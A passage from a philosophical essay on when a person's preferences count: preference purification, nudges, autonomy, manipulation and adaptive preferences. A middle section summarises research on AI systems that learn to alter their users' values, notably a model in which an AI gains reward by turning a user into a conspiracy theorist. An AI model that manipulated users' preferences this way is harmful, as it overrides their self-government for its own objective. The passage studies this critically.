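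Economists can avoid the circle when the error is a mistake of fact, as when the man ordered a cake he wrongly believed was nut-free. The dispute is about people who know the facts and still choose differently in different settings. Beck argues that we can purify their preferences without an inner agent if we think of rationality as coherence among attitudes rather than the product of a special mental process. On his account, a person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones.

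He adapts an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. A woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is up to her, but she intends to take the cake. These attitudes clash, and replacing her intention to eat cake with an intention to eat fruit would remove the clash, so fruit is her purified preference. This reasoning doesn't require assuming that a rational agent inside her wanted fruit all along.

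But dropping her intention to stay healthy is also a single change that would remove the clash. Beck breaks the tie with widely shared beliefs about welfare, such as the belief that health is generally good for people. He uses these beliefs only to choose between equally small repairs, not to override a preference that is already coherent and well informed, which he treats as better evidence about a person's welfare. This is a modest use of an outside standard, but it means coherence alone does not settle the choice in favor of the fruit.

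Timing also affects the result. Beck acknowledges that the woman's next choice of cake may cement her taste for it and so remove the incoherence. Someone purifying her preferences before that choice could conclude that fruit was better for her, but afterwards they would have more evidence for cake. A cafeteria manager could exploit this by displaying cake prominently until her attitudes consistently favored it. Mary's case is a further difficulty because her attitudes may be perfectly coherent in both worlds, leaving nothing to repair in either.

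Hausman originally denied that preference purification needs an inner agent. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he concedes that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden were right about the position in *Nudge*, but defends nudging on other grounds. He describes a friend with borderline diabetes who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse one evening and regrets it the next morning. Her regret may express her real values, or she may be "a repressed epicure" who has not shaken off an ascetic upbringing. Policymakers cannot tell which, but they can know that two helpings are bad for most people like her.

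Hausman therefore justifies nudges by rules of thumb about what is good for people. For example, fruit is a healthier dessert than mousse, better health is good, and eating mousse instead has no generally important benefit. The rules have exceptions, but a nudge does little harm to people they don't fit, because anyone who wants the mousse can still have it. On this view, signs telling pedestrians in London which way to look are justified if they prevent accidents, and nobody needs to work out what each pedestrian would prefer after purification.

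This gives choice architects an independent standard, but it requires giving up the phrase "as judged by themselves". Hausman thinks Sunstein has already partly given it up. Sunstein first calls people's own judgements the lodestar, then says more specifically that the lodestar is welfare and that people's judgements are a good, if imperfect, test of it. Hausman takes the second statement to withdraw the first. If judgements are only evidence, they can be discounted where they would have been the same either way. His alternative still assumes that policymakers have the authority to promote benefits that hardly anyone contests, and it works best where such benefits exist. Thomas cannot decide whether to risk the operation just from knowing that it is good to be healthier.

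### Choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to take guidance from choices themselves, without relying on hidden preferences or a separate measure of welfare. They describe each choice situation by a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options. The ancillary condition *d* is a feature of the setting, such as which option is the default, that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to its merits. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

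Suppose an insurer adds a Platinum plan with the same cover as Gold at a higher price, and Mary would never take it while Gold was on offer. She then unambiguously chooses Gold over Platinum. But she takes Bronze in one setting and Gold in another, so she does not unambiguously choose either over the other. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, their ranking contains no cycles. They also show that no criterion can rank more options without overruling a choice. However, their ranking does not determine which plan should be Mary's default, much as Dung's cautious reasoner does not conclude whether Nixon was a pacifist.

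To get an answer, a planner has to discard some of the conflicting choices, and she might ask the person which ones should count. Suppose someone decides on Monday to eat fruit on Tuesday, but picks cake when Tuesday comes. Some economists would trust Monday's choice because it is free from temptation, while others would trust Tuesday's because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. If the planner asks in advance which choice should count, the person is as far from the reward as when choosing the fruit, so the answer can't impartially settle whether distance improves judgment. Asking the person to choose between that answer and the choice it excluded only produces another choice that has to be justified. Bernheim and Rangel say that this process has "no logical stopping point".

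Bernheim and Rangel prefer to discard choices on evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Suppose a man chooses *x* when someone describes both options aloud, and *y* when part of the description is written. If he had to read that part in a dark room, his choice of *x* is the better guide to what he prefers. Bernheim and Rangel also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They call such situations provisionally suspect. They count a choice as a mistake if the person made it in a suspect situation and her choices in other situations contradict it.

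Whether this avoids circularity depends on what makes a process faulty. The car is approaching whatever the pedestrian wants, so his failure to see it is an error by a standard independent of his preferences. The case of the written description in the dark room is similar. Both cases involve mistakes about what the options are, and an investigator can establish such mistakes without first deciding which option the person ought to prefer.

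A fault is much harder to find when the person has the facts right. Suppose Thomas hears the same risks and benefits in both worlds, but gives more weight to whichever his doctor emphasises. To call one weighting faulty, an economist would need to know how much weight the risks deserve, which the economist was supposed to learn from Thomas's preference. Brain scans may show that he attended to the risks more closely in one world than in the other, but not how closely he should have.

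Addiction falls between these cases. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that repeated drug use disrupts a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so choices made near those cues rest on badly processed information. An inaccurate forecast is a fault by a factual standard, but an addict's choice near the drug is not necessarily a mistake, since he might make the same choice with an accurate forecast. Bernheim and Rangel would look for guidance in choices he makes away from the cues, such as advance commitments.

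Even clear evidence of poor processing can leave the planner without an answer. If Mary never looks beyond the default, she fails to consider her options properly in both worlds, and discarding both choices leaves the planner with none from which to infer her preference. When most of a person's choices are suspect, Bernheim and Rangel would allow the planner to substitute the choices of otherwise similar people whose decisions are sound. This helps only if those people's preferences are similar too.

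### People whom the default does not sway

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018), Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck make a comparable inference with statistics. They estimate what people prefer from those who would choose the same option however it was presented. Suppose a firm randomly gives new employees one of two retirement forms, and 40 per cent enrol when they must opt in, while 90 per cent stay enrolled when they must opt out.

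Anyone who takes the trouble to opt in would presumably also stay in by default, so about 40 per cent of employees would enrol under either form. The 10 per cent who opt out would presumably not have opted in, so they would decline under either form. These consistent choosers make up half the workforce. The share of them who prefer enrolment is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, or 80 per cent.

The firm can calculate this without seeing any employee fill in both forms. The calculation relies on four assumptions:

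- The form affects what employees choose, but not which outcome they prefer.
- The two groups do not differ in ways that affect how they would choose, which random assignment ensures on average.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both forms prefers that option.
- Nobody is contrary enough to enrol only when enrolment is not the default.

The third assumption fails if the same bias operates under both forms. An employee might always decline because she gives too much weight to this month's pay, and the calculation would count her mistake as a preference. The first can fail if employees read a default as advice, although Goldin and Reck find this unlikely in the firm they study, a large American health care and insurance company. The firm switched from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent before the switch and 85.9 per cent after. By the same calculation,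 63.2 per cent of its employees are consistent, and 77.7 per cent of those prefer enrolment.

Extending such a figure to everyone else requires another assumption. In the invented firm, the other half of the workforce would follow whichever default they were given. If none of them prefers enrolment, the share of the whole workforce that prefers it is 40 per cent, and if all of them do, it is 90 per cent. The firm can use 80 per cent for everyone only if whether the default sways an employee is unrelated to what she prefers. Goldin and Reck call this consistency independence, and say it is likely to fail in many applications. For example, people with little at stake may not bother to fill in a form, and the stakes may be lower for those who would rather not enrol.

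Their data give a reason for doubt. When they grouped employees by age, sex, race and pay, consistent choosers tended to prefer enrolment more often in the groups where they were more common. The table shows how much their estimate for the whole workforce depends on their assumptions.

| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|
| The first three assumptions only | At least 35.0% |
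| All four assumptions | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and susceptibility is unrelated to preference | 77.7% |
| All four, and consistent choosers are at least as likely as others to prefer enrolment | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and susceptibility is unrelated to preference among employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 75.0% |
| All four, and differences in susceptibility within each such group come only from how much is at stake | 69.2% |

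Most of these estimates suggest that a majority prefers enrolment, but the enrolment records do not show which row to trust. Goldin and Reck propose getting more evidence by changing something, such as how hard it is to switch, that makes people less susceptible to the default without changing which outcome they prefer. Suppose an employer simplifies the form, and enrolment rises from 40 to 45 per cent under opting in and falls from 90 to 75 per cent under opting out. Consistent choosers now make up 45 + 25 = 70 per cent of the workforce, up from 50. Only 5 of the 20 added percentage points are people who prefer enrolment. That is 25 per cent of the newly consistent group, so applying the original 80 per cent to them would have been badly wrong. The change still gives no direct evidence about the preferences of the 30 per cent who continue to follow the default.

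Goldin and Reck also assume in their mathematics that every employee has a definite preference, including those who follow the default, an assumption that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reject. Goldin and Reck allow that a reader who thinks inconsistent choosers have no relevant preference can use only the figure for consistent ones. But consistent choosers get the same outcome under either form, apart from the bother of switching. The default decides the outcome only for people like Mary, and the 80 per cent figure excludes them.

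## Asking whether a person endorses how a preference arose

Mary's employer could instead explain that she prefers the Bronze plan because it was the default, and ask whether she minds having come to prefer it that way. If she doesn't, he might treat the preference as her own. Philosophers who write about autonomy, or self-government, have worked on tests like this since the 1970s. The tests are meant to separate attitudes a person can call her own from attitudes that someone else has planted in her. Most of these philosophers also want the test to be content-neutral, so that a nun and a gambler could both pass.

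### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt began the modern discussion with "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He compared two drug addicts who both crave a drug and take it. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him to act. The other is pleased with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is a desire for a particular desire to move one to act. On his view, the unwilling addict's craving is in an important sense not his own, because he has sided against it.

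That seems right about the unwilling addict, but Gary Watson, in "Free Agency" (1975), asked what gives the second-order volition its authority. It is also a desire, so it only adds one more desire to the conflict. It might come from vanity or a harsh upbringing, as the gambler suspected his views about shame did. If it has authority because the addict wants to have it, then that further want needs authority too, which leads to a regress.

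Frankfurt thought people could end the regress without being arbitrary. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he compared a person reflecting on her desires to someone checking a sum, who could go on checking forever but sensibly stops once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. Likewise, someone who commits to a desire without reservation expects that further reflection would not change her mind, so she doesn't need to consult her third- or fourth-order desires.

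This explains why it can be reasonable to stop checking. But the right answer to a sum doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. A bookkeeper who learned a faulty multiplication table would get the same wrong total at every check and be just as sure of it. A convert who threw herself wholeheartedly into the group might be in the same position. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, since he held that how people come to identify with their desires doesn't affect whether they act freely. His view is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone filter out the effects of manipulation, because successful manipulation leaves people wholehearted.

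Watson proposed that authority belongs to a person's values, not to a higher layer of desire. Her values are what she would say makes for a good life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. This better explains why the unwilling addict's craving lacks authority, since she sees nothing good in the drug. But recruiters can change what people value as well as what they want, and a convert can calmly describe her new idea of a good life.

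### Independence and distortion

The moral philosopher Gerald Dworkin added a condition on the endorsement itself. In essays from 1976 and 1981, he required that a person identify with her desires and that this identification have *procedural independence*, meaning that nobody has influenced it in a way that makes it alien to her. Hypnotic suggestion, for example, would destroy this independence.

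This account depends on what "independence" means. It can't mean freedom from all influence, since parents, teachers and friends shape everyone's ability to reflect. Dworkin recognised this and said the task was to distinguish influences that subvert a person's critical faculties from those that improve them. But if "subvert" means "lead her to endorse desires that should not count", the definition is circular.

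A more modest reading avoids the circle, but only where the workshops weaken reasoning in general. An investigator could test whether they made people worse at reasoning about matters unrelated to the church, such as spotting the flaw in an advertisement. Several nights without sleep would probably lower their scores, and the investigator could detect this without deciding whether prayer is worthwhile. However, a recruit might sleep well, solve every puzzle and still have learned to treat each doubt as a symptom of selfishness. To call that lesson subversion, the investigator needs a view about how people ought to treat their doubts.

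Dworkin later stopped requiring identification. One of his worries in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) was that a person could achieve it simply by adjusting her higher-order desires to fit her existing motives. He now thought autonomy depended on the capacity to ask whether one accepts one's motives, and to change them if one doesn't.

John Christman shifted the focus from whether a person endorses a preference now to how it developed. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

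People can reject a process and still embrace its result. A pianist may have fought her father over every childhood lesson and still love the piano now. Christman's later version, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), therefore asks whether she would feel alienated from the trait itself after reflecting on how she acquired it. She would be alienated only if she felt estranged from her love of the piano and judged that it didn't fit any life story she could accept. Christman asks how she would respond in a variety of conditions, and he excludes reflection influenced by distorting factors.

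Requiring a variety of conditions makes the test more informative. Suppose a convert feels at ease with her history while she lives in the group's house, but would be appalled by it after a month at her grandmother's. She would pass her friend's test but fail Christman's.

The exclusion of distorting factors is harder to apply. Drugs and blind rage clearly distort reflection because they impair it on almost any subject. But a convert may reflect on her recruitment using ideas she learned from the recruiters, and find nothing to regret. If only general impairments count as distortion, her reflection is undistorted and her preference passes the test. If distortion includes any influence that leads her to accept what she should reject, her preference may fail, but only because someone has already decided what she should reject.

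### Describing manipulation directly

A person cannot have approved all her values, even if an undistorted earlier self approved each later change. Robert Noggle explained in a 2005 essay on autonomy and the paradox of self-creation that nobody could have created herself entirely, because a newborn has no values with which to approve anything. Her earliest values must come from genes, parents and luck. Anyone who requires a person to have authorised all her values must either conclude that nobody has values of her own or exempt the earliest ones.

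Noggle chose the exemption, treating the first reasonably stable set of attitudes as the child's own even though she did not choose them. He judges later changes by how they relate to the self she already has. This is a plausible stopping point because there was no earlier self for the first values to displace. But it oddly implies that a woman who grew up in the church may hold her beliefs authentically, while the same beliefs remain suspect in a convert who acquired them at 21.

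Alfred Mele tried to say directly what makes some histories bad. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes two gifted philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else, and she acquired her values in an ordinary way. Beth has other interests. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann without Beth's knowledge. When Beth examines her new enthusiasm, she approves of it. Testing whether each woman now endorses her values can't distinguish them, but most people think that only Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own.

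Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for control over her mental life, and that she neither arranged this herself nor can readily shed the values they gave her. His condition requires only that Ann's history be free of this kind of interference, not that she created her own values, so it avoids the regress Noggle describes. It also avoids the word "valid", since we can tell that someone changed Beth's values overnight without deciding how hard a philosopher ought to work.

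The condition works best when the method is as crude as the dean's. Recruiters who use lectures, singing and affection work partly through a newcomer's capacities, by controlling what she hears and how tired she is when she hears it. Mele's description leaves unclear how much of this counts as bypassing those capacities. Courts have a similar problem distinguishing undue influence on a will from a daughter's persistence. Some beneficial changes also bypass a person's control. A patient who recovers from psychosis after compulsory treatment had little say in how her preferences changed, but few people would ignore what she now wants.

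Noggle had suggested in 1996 that manipulation depends on what the influencer intends. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards he thinks they should meet, as when he frightens her about something he knows to be harmless. His intentions are a matter of fact, so this definition isn't circular either. But identifying manipulators is different from identifying valid preferences. A recruiter who sincerely believes that exhaustion opens the heart would not be manipulating anyone on this definition, yet his methods could still leave the newcomer with preferences she would never have formed if she had slept.

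### Whether the earlier or the later self should judge

The convert before the workshops and the convert after them may disagree about whether the change was good. Relying on the later self is appealing because she knows what the new life is like. Elizabeth Harman examined this appeal in a 2009 paper on reasoning of the form "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it". Such reasoning is often sound, as when someone makes herself go for a run. But Harman also considers a teenager who has a baby and is later glad she did because she loves the child. Her gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that she was wise to have a baby so young. Had she waited, she might have been just as glad about a different child.

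Later approval can be a poor guide even when nothing is wrong with the approval itself, as with this young mother, whom nobody has manipulated. Her attachment gives her a reason to be glad, but she did not have that reason when she was deciding. Milder attachments form after ordinary choices. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. One would expect this of Mary, who had no firm view about health insurance.

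The earlier self isn't a clearly better judge. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve describes Paul, a struggling artist who might become a successful banker with a banker's values. Voorhoeve scores each life by how far it satisfies a given set of values, from 0 for the worst possibility to 1 for the best. For Paul the artist, the best is being a successful artist who loves art, and the worst is being a struggling artist with a banker's values. If he is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, his present life scores 0.8. As an artist he gives the banker's life 0.3, but if he became a banker he would give it 1.

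If we judge each life by the values Paul would hold while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. Voorhoeve objects that this ignores Paul's interest in shaping his own values. Help in staying devoted to art would count as worth less to him than being turned into a contented banker. If we judge by his present values instead, the change lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But once he is a banker, we would be judging his life by values he no longer holds, and would have to say that turning him back into an artist would benefit him.

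Compromises have both problems. Suppose we judge Paul's welfare by averaging his values over time, and he spends thirty years with an artist's values and then ten with a banker's. Voorhoeve points out that evening classes to revive his love of art could then improve his welfare, even though as a banker he sees no value in them.

Voorhoeve assumes throughout that nobody coerced Paul or subverted his thinking. If someone had, he says, this might discredit the banker's view of his own life. The assumption simplifies the case, but it also sets aside the difficulty Dworkin ran into, since an observer would have to recognise subversion before deciding which of Paul's two selves to trust.

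### The same scores for an education and an indoctrination

An invented case shows why the scores a person gives her life can't settle which of her preferences count. If Nadia's values stay as they are, she will score her life 5. If they change, her earlier self would score the resulting life 2, and her later self will score it 9.

In one version, Nadia plans to take over her family's shop and goes to university to study accounting. She wanders into a lecture on mosses, argues with the lecturer for a year and becomes a badly paid botanist. In the other, she joins a group that cuts her off from her family, keeps her short of sleep and teaches her that only selfish people leave, and she ends up selling flowers for it in car parks. In both versions, her earlier self would pity the person she becomes, but that person thinks she has an excellent life.

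A rule that follows the earlier self compares 5 with 2 and rejects both changes. A rule that lets each self judge the life she lives compares 5 with 9 and approves both. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), that people should average the values of their past, present and future selves, giving some selves more weight than others. If the later Nadia gets weight *w* and the earlier one gets the rest, the changed life scores

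2(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 2 + 7*w*.

This exceeds 5 when *w* is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. With equal weights the average is 5.5 and both changes are approved, while a weight of 40 per cent gives 4.8 and both are rejected. We could also ask how the later Nadia would score the life she gave up, but that score could be the same in both versions too. If all the scores match, a rule that uses only the scores must give the same answer for the education and the indoctrination.

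The argument only requires that the two stories could produce the same scores. In practice the scores might well differ. Indoctrinated people might be less happy than they claim, and evidence of that would matter. Pettigrew's weights can also reflect more than scores, because he gives more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one. This would count against a sudden brainwashing like Beth's, but a patient group could change Nadia's values as gradually as a university would.

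### Eight rules for changing preferences

The computer scientists Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which studies AI systems that can alter what their users want. In their model, a system takes a series of actions that affect a person. Each of the person's possible states of mind has its own reward function, which scores every action, and some actions change the person's state of mind.

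They describe Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Seeing the theories turns him into a believer, who scores being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system maximises the total of Bob's scores, each taken from his state of mind at the time. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 10 + 10 = 20, while showing him the theories at both steps earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30, while showing him the theories at every step earns 100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore does best by making Bob a conspiracy theorist, although he initially hates the idea.

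Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's. She is slumped on the couch looking at her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she does not want nudges. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would trust the energised Diana and the original Bob, but no general rule based only on the mathematical structure can favour the influenced state of mind in her case and the uninfluenced one in his. Carroll and colleagues add that the trainer might be paternalistic, so even trusting the energised Diana is open to dispute.

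They compare eight rules, which the table describes in ordinary language.

| Rule | How it scores what the system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step by the person's state of mind at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Every step by the person's last state of mind | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| Initial | Every step by the person's first state of mind | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
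| Natural shifts | By the states of mind the person would have had without the system | Gives up improvements on that course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the system may not alter how the person's mind would have developed | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic | Each step by its immediate score | Permits influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
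| Privileged | Every step by one chosen state of mind | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Permits only plans that every reachable state of mind rates at least as highly as inaction | May leave only inaction |

The initial rule can wrongly keep people as they are or wrongly change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the rule rewards the system for keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues show the opposite problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system following his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

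The last rule is the most cautious. It allows influence only when all of a person's possible selves welcome it. Among the permitted plans, it chooses one that no other permitted plan improves on for some selves without being worse for others. Bob's possible selves disagree with one another, as do Diana's, so in both cases the system must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their deliberately simple examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

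Carroll and colleagues have to rely on a judgement outside their formal model to call Bob's conversion undesirable. Readers can share this judgement without having gone through his conversion, so, unlike a convert's approval, it doesn't depend on the conversion being judged. But it has to come from the story about conspiracy theories, because the model uses the same numbers for Diana's case.

### Whether she could have turned back

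Nadia's two histories differ in how her values changed. Nora Ammann, a researcher who writes about AI and changing values, proposes a criterion based on how such changes happen. She imagines three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something in the music, spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts, and gradually learns to hear it. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. The third has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, software that selects videos for its users, shows this person so many jazz videos that they become obsessed.

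All three end up loving jazz, so no content filter can distinguish them. Ammann suggests that a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person determined it herself and remained able to slow, stop or redirect it. The attentive listener meets both criteria well, while the cult member meets them poorly. The viewer falls in between, because nobody forced them to watch, but the company that built the software had its own reasons for keeping them watching.

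A person's ability to change course is partly a matter of fact. An investigator can find out whether Nadia had money for a bus ticket, whether anyone punished people who left, and whether she could telephone her family. The case is harder if she remains free to leave but the process removes her wish to. If "able to stop" means "would have stopped if she had wanted to", a group can satisfy the condition by making sure she never wants to stop.

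Ammann offers her criterion as a starting point and says she wants to test it on parenting and education. Both are difficult cases for it. Most people have fewer doubts about teaching children to read than about recommender systems, even though a seven-year-old can't leave school and a viewer can close a video at any time. Parenthood raises a different problem, because adults who freely decide to have children usually can't reverse the decision after it has changed them.

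Teachers could reply that schooling ought to leave pupils better able to question what their teachers told them. This suggests another way to tell the botanist from the flower seller, which is to ask each Nadia for the best case against her present life and what would make her give it up. If the botanist can answer and the flower seller can only say that such questions are selfish, they differ in a way that doesn't depend on whether mosses matter more than flowers. The justification for this test stops at a judgement that people should be able to question their values. The group may reject that judgement, but it is more modest than a ruling on how Nadia should live.

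More recent work on AI uses similar evaluative words. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) deals with conversations in which AI chatbots may weaken users' hold on their own values, and includes instructions for deciding whether this has happened. The instructions exclude cases that appear to be "genuine learning rather than inappropriate adoption". They also give more concrete signs of such learning, such as a user changing a moral view after the chatbot corrects a factual mistake. Raters can use these signs without a theory of legitimate change, but in difficult cases they must still judge for themselves what is "genuine" or "inappropriate".

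Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should govern how preferences develop, instead of treating them as fixed targets. They want people's values to remain, among other things, "reflectively endorsed" and "bounded against manipulation". The first phrase raises Watson's question about what gives the endorsement authority, and applying the second requires something like Mele's account of bypassing. Kanwal and Tran also emphasise that measuring a preference can help to create it. This could happen with the question Mary's employer wanted to ask, because she may never have thought about how she came to prefer Bronze, and his wording could produce the endorsement he hopes to discover.

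### Preferences about how one's preferences may change

Carroll and colleagues note that the people in their model can score what a system does, but cannot directly score a change from one state of mind to another. They suggest that adding such scores might better capture whether influence is legitimate. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues distinguish two attitudes. A *meta-preference* is about which preferences to have, such as a wish to be free of a prejudice. A *preference-change preference* is about how one's preferences form, such as a wish not to be influenced subliminally.

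The distinction helps with Nadia. Before either change, she might say that she would hate to become a botanist but is willing to let lectures and arguments change her mind. She might also say that she never wants anyone to change it by depriving her of sleep. The earlier Nadia scores both new lives at 2, but she accepts one route and rejects the other. Her attitude to the routes predates both of them, so neither the university nor the group can have produced it. Ted's wish to quit smoking likewise came before the pictures on the packets.

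This works only if she considered the matter beforehand. Many people have no view about how their values may change until it happens, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, are impossible to imagine properly in advance. Past influences also shape a person's views about which influences are acceptable. If Nadia had grown up in the group, she might have learned to see a university lecture as spiritually harmful and a sleepless night of chanting as the way to clear her head. She would then have preference-change preferences that allow the indoctrination but rule out the education.

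In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke considers the objection that changing a person's preferences violates her higher-order preference that nobody interfere with them. She replies on behalf of preference utilitarians that one can change the higher-order preference first, and then change the lower-order one without violating any remaining preference against interference. A preference that nobody interfere with this very preference would be harder to get around, but Zinke points out that enough satisfaction elsewhere could outweigh the violation.

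Zinke thinks it is sometimes right to change what people want. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents may do well to interest her in painting. But Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates strong new preferences for whatever is already the case. Everyone who plugs in is perfectly satisfied, yet Zinke finds it counterintuitive that anyone should be obliged to plug in. A rule could exclude the machine by giving priority to the preferences people already have and allowing changes only when those cannot be satisfied. She doubts that preference utilitarians can justify such a rule, because the natural reasons for it appeal to autonomy or to being the author of one's own preferences, rather than to the amount of satisfaction.

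Franklin and colleagues reply to defenders of idealisation that a person may or may not want calm and reflection to guide her, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge at more emotional moments. They therefore think any account of acting in someone's best interests must consult her meta-preferences, though they add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

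That qualification is sensible, but it also requires someone to decide how much weight to give each level. The person's own view about the weights would be a further preference, which the group could also have taught her. Preferences about change are useful evidence when they predate the disputed influence, but if a group has shaped a person since childhood, there may be no earlier preference to consult.

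## Preferences adapted to deprivation, and standards that do not rest on preference

Growing up in poverty and subordination can also shape what someone wants, without any group setting out to recruit her. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she knew that this was how things were and would be. She might well tell an official that her wages were acceptable, but her answer would be weak evidence that they were fair, because a lifetime of such treatment had taught her to expect nothing better.

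### Wants that shrink to fit

The political theorist Jon Elster analysed preferences adapted to deprivation in "Sour Grapes", an essay in Sen and Williams's volume. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and no longer wants them. If welfare means getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from him doesn't reduce his welfare. But he doesn't want them only because he can't have them, so it is hard to justify withholding them on the grounds that he doesn't want them.

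An *adaptive preference*, in Elster's sense, is one that forms when a person's wants adjust to her options through a process she doesn't control. Wanting what she can't have is painful, and a psychological drive relieves that pain without her awareness. In deliberate character planning, she instead notices her frustration and sets out to change her wants, as Stoics and Buddhists advise. Elster thinks the results often differ too. Planners try to see more value in what they have, while people who adapt disparage what they can't have and tend to become meeker than their situation requires. But he says that in general the two can be told apart only by how the want arose.

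Adaptation doesn't need a manipulator like Beth's brainwashers either. Rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but Elster denies that this benefit explains the subjects' wants. The subjects adapt because they themselves would find constant frustration intolerable.

Learning is harder to separate from adaptation. A farm worker who moves to the city may come to prefer it because he has discovered what it offers, or because he has resigned himself to it. Elster suggests that moving him back would help to show which explanation is right. If he had only resigned himself to the city, he would resign himself to the country in turn and prefer it again, whereas if he had learned what the city offers, he would normally still prefer the city. The test is imperfect, because a preference caused by addiction can also survive a change of surroundings.

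Elster tentatively adds a formal test. Suppose a person's options change from one set to another. Let *x* P<sub>1</sub> *y* mean that she prefers *x* to *y* when she has the first set, and let P<sub>2</sub> mean the same for the second. Her preferences pass if there is no pair of options for which

*x* P<sub>1</sub> *y* and *y* P<sub>2</sub> *x*.

Elster's test allows a preference to fade into indifference, or indifference to grow into a preference, but it does not allow a preference to reverse. The fox can stop caring about grapes, but losing them gives him no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. In another of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, and would rather be free than either. Once inside the camp, he ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last.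 He fails the test because he now prefers being a guard to both alternatives, which reverses two of his earlier preferences.

This test requires two sets of options to compare, and Jayamma may have only ever had one. Learning can also reverse a preference, so failing the test doesn't prove adaptation. Elster admits he has no general criterion for autonomous wants. He can list processes that distort wants, but he can't say with confidence that every want unaffected by them is autonomous.

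### Two societies that each prefer themselves

Elster uses the Industrial Revolution to show how adaptation affects a whole society's judgement. Suppose that people in a pre-industrial society, *x*, prefer it to both an early industrial society, *y*, and a richer industrial society, *z*, but that once they have industrialised, they prefer *z* to *y* and *y* to *x*. Between *x* and *y*, each population then prefers its own society, just as Mary prefers whichever health plan she starts in.

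These rankings alone don't give a utilitarian an answer. Measuring and adding up satisfaction does, but Elster finds that answer unacceptable. He supposes people were more satisfied in *x* than in *y*, because industrial life has taught them to want *z*, which they don't have. The total then favours *x*. Elster objects that a small loss of satisfaction can't outweigh every gain in autonomy, because otherwise governments could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

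Elster's objection is persuasive, but it relies on a judgement about which wants are worth having, and that judgement does not come from either population's preferences. He needs it because he thinks the new wants of early industrial workers freed them from resignation, but that at some later stage the pursuit of material goods becomes an addiction.

Nussbaum makes a similar criticism. Children who would like to fly give up the idea, and she once hoped to be the best opera singer in the world. People usually abandon such hopes because they can't fulfil them, without deliberately changing their characters, and nobody thinks politics should correct this. In her view, Jayamma's case differs because Jayamma stopped expecting fair treatment at work, which people have a right to, while nobody has a right to a career in opera. Elster therefore needs a theory of justice and of the most important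 human goods, which his account of how wants form doesn't provide.

### A list that doesn't depend on what people want

The most direct escape from the circle is to judge an arrangement by an independent standard of what is good for people. Nussbaum's standard is a list of ten central capabilities, or real opportunities to do and be certain things. Its headings are:

- life;
- bodily health;
- bodily integrity, including safety from violence;
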